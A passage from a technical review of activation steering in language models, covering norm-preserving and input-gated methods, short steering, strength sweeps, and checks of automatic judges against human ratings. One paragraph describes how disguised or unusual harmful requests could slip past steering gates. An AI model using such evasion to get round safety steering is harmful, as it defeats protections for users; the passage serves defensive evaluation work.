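*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also preserves a norm, but it is the norm of the whole activation. Its method, COAST, sets a target for how closely the activation should align with the steering direction and finds the least disruptive change that reaches it. The paper reports a better trade-off between steering and capability.

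Other methods vary the strength with the input. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text. Its output h, between 0 and 1, decides how much steering each token gets:

new activation = (1 − h) × original + h × steered

Neutral tokens have an h near 0 and hardly change. Adding the method to existing steering methods improved the trade-off between toxicity and usefulness, and it did better than three other selective methods. It also worked on an image generator and added little computation.

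In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) weaken steering on prompts unlike the examples used to build it. They found that several strong methods improved truthfulness scores but substantially lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Their method did better than earlier ones in nearly all combinations of model and task, and largely preserved other abilities.

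Both kinds of gate could fail on disguised requests. Goyal and Daumé found that these requests can produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a classifier might leave steering off. An unusual attack might also look unfamiliar enough to switch steering off. Testing with only ordinary risky prompts would not reveal either failure.

Zhu and Zhu instead stop steering early. On four language models and five tasks, steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the first four generated tokens, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and preserved more capability. In the two tasks about the format of the final answer, the effect lasted through the model's written reasoning. Steering throughout was more effective in some cases. Short steering was competitive with the more complicated method of gradually reducing the strength.

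A shorter intervention, which steers fewer tokens, may need a much higher strength. Zhu and Zhu calculate the strength at which steering one token approximately matches the effect of steering many on a single attention head, the part of a layer that combines information from earlier tokens. If the head gives equal weight to 128 tokens steered at 0.1, the matching strength for one token is 12.8. This calculation doesn't predict the best strength for the whole model, so the developer has to run a separate sweep for each length. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength for each length by the 80% rule described earlier, so a flaw in that rule's capability score would affect every length they compared.

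A method that improves the trade-off curve still relies on the same proxies to measure it. For example, Zhu and Zhu plot safety against accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so their curve would not show damage to a summary's factual accuracy. Input-dependent steering makes quality tests on harmless prompts even less informative, because the gate stays mostly closed on those prompts.

### Human ratings

Automatic judges can make errors that only a comparison with human ratings reveals. Luo, Liang and Xuan had three people rate each of 1,368 free-text responses, and the raters almost always agreed. In the main test, steering raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without reducing it when the user was right. For Qwen3-14B, the rise was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

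The automatic judge did much worse. Its macro-F1 against the human ratings, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight, was 0.56. This was well below the 0.80 the researchers had required in advance, so they treated the results that depended on the judge as descriptive only. A developer can make the same check on a few hundred outputs before using a judge for a whole sweep. The sample should include some outputs from the highest strengths, where ruined outputs are most common.

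The human results cover only 64 facts and responses of at most 64 tokens, and nearly every response reached that cap. Raters found all but one of the responses coherent, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would agree on damaged text. It also can't show problems that appear later in a long answer.

For video, a person can watch a random sample of pairs, each with an unsteered video and one steered at the chosen strength, without knowing which is which. The sample must be large enough to catch uncommon failures. If none of 30 steered videos is ruined, the true share of ruined videos could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 is ruined, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The clips last a few seconds, so watching 300 pairs takes a few hours at most, although some will show the material that steering is meant to remove.
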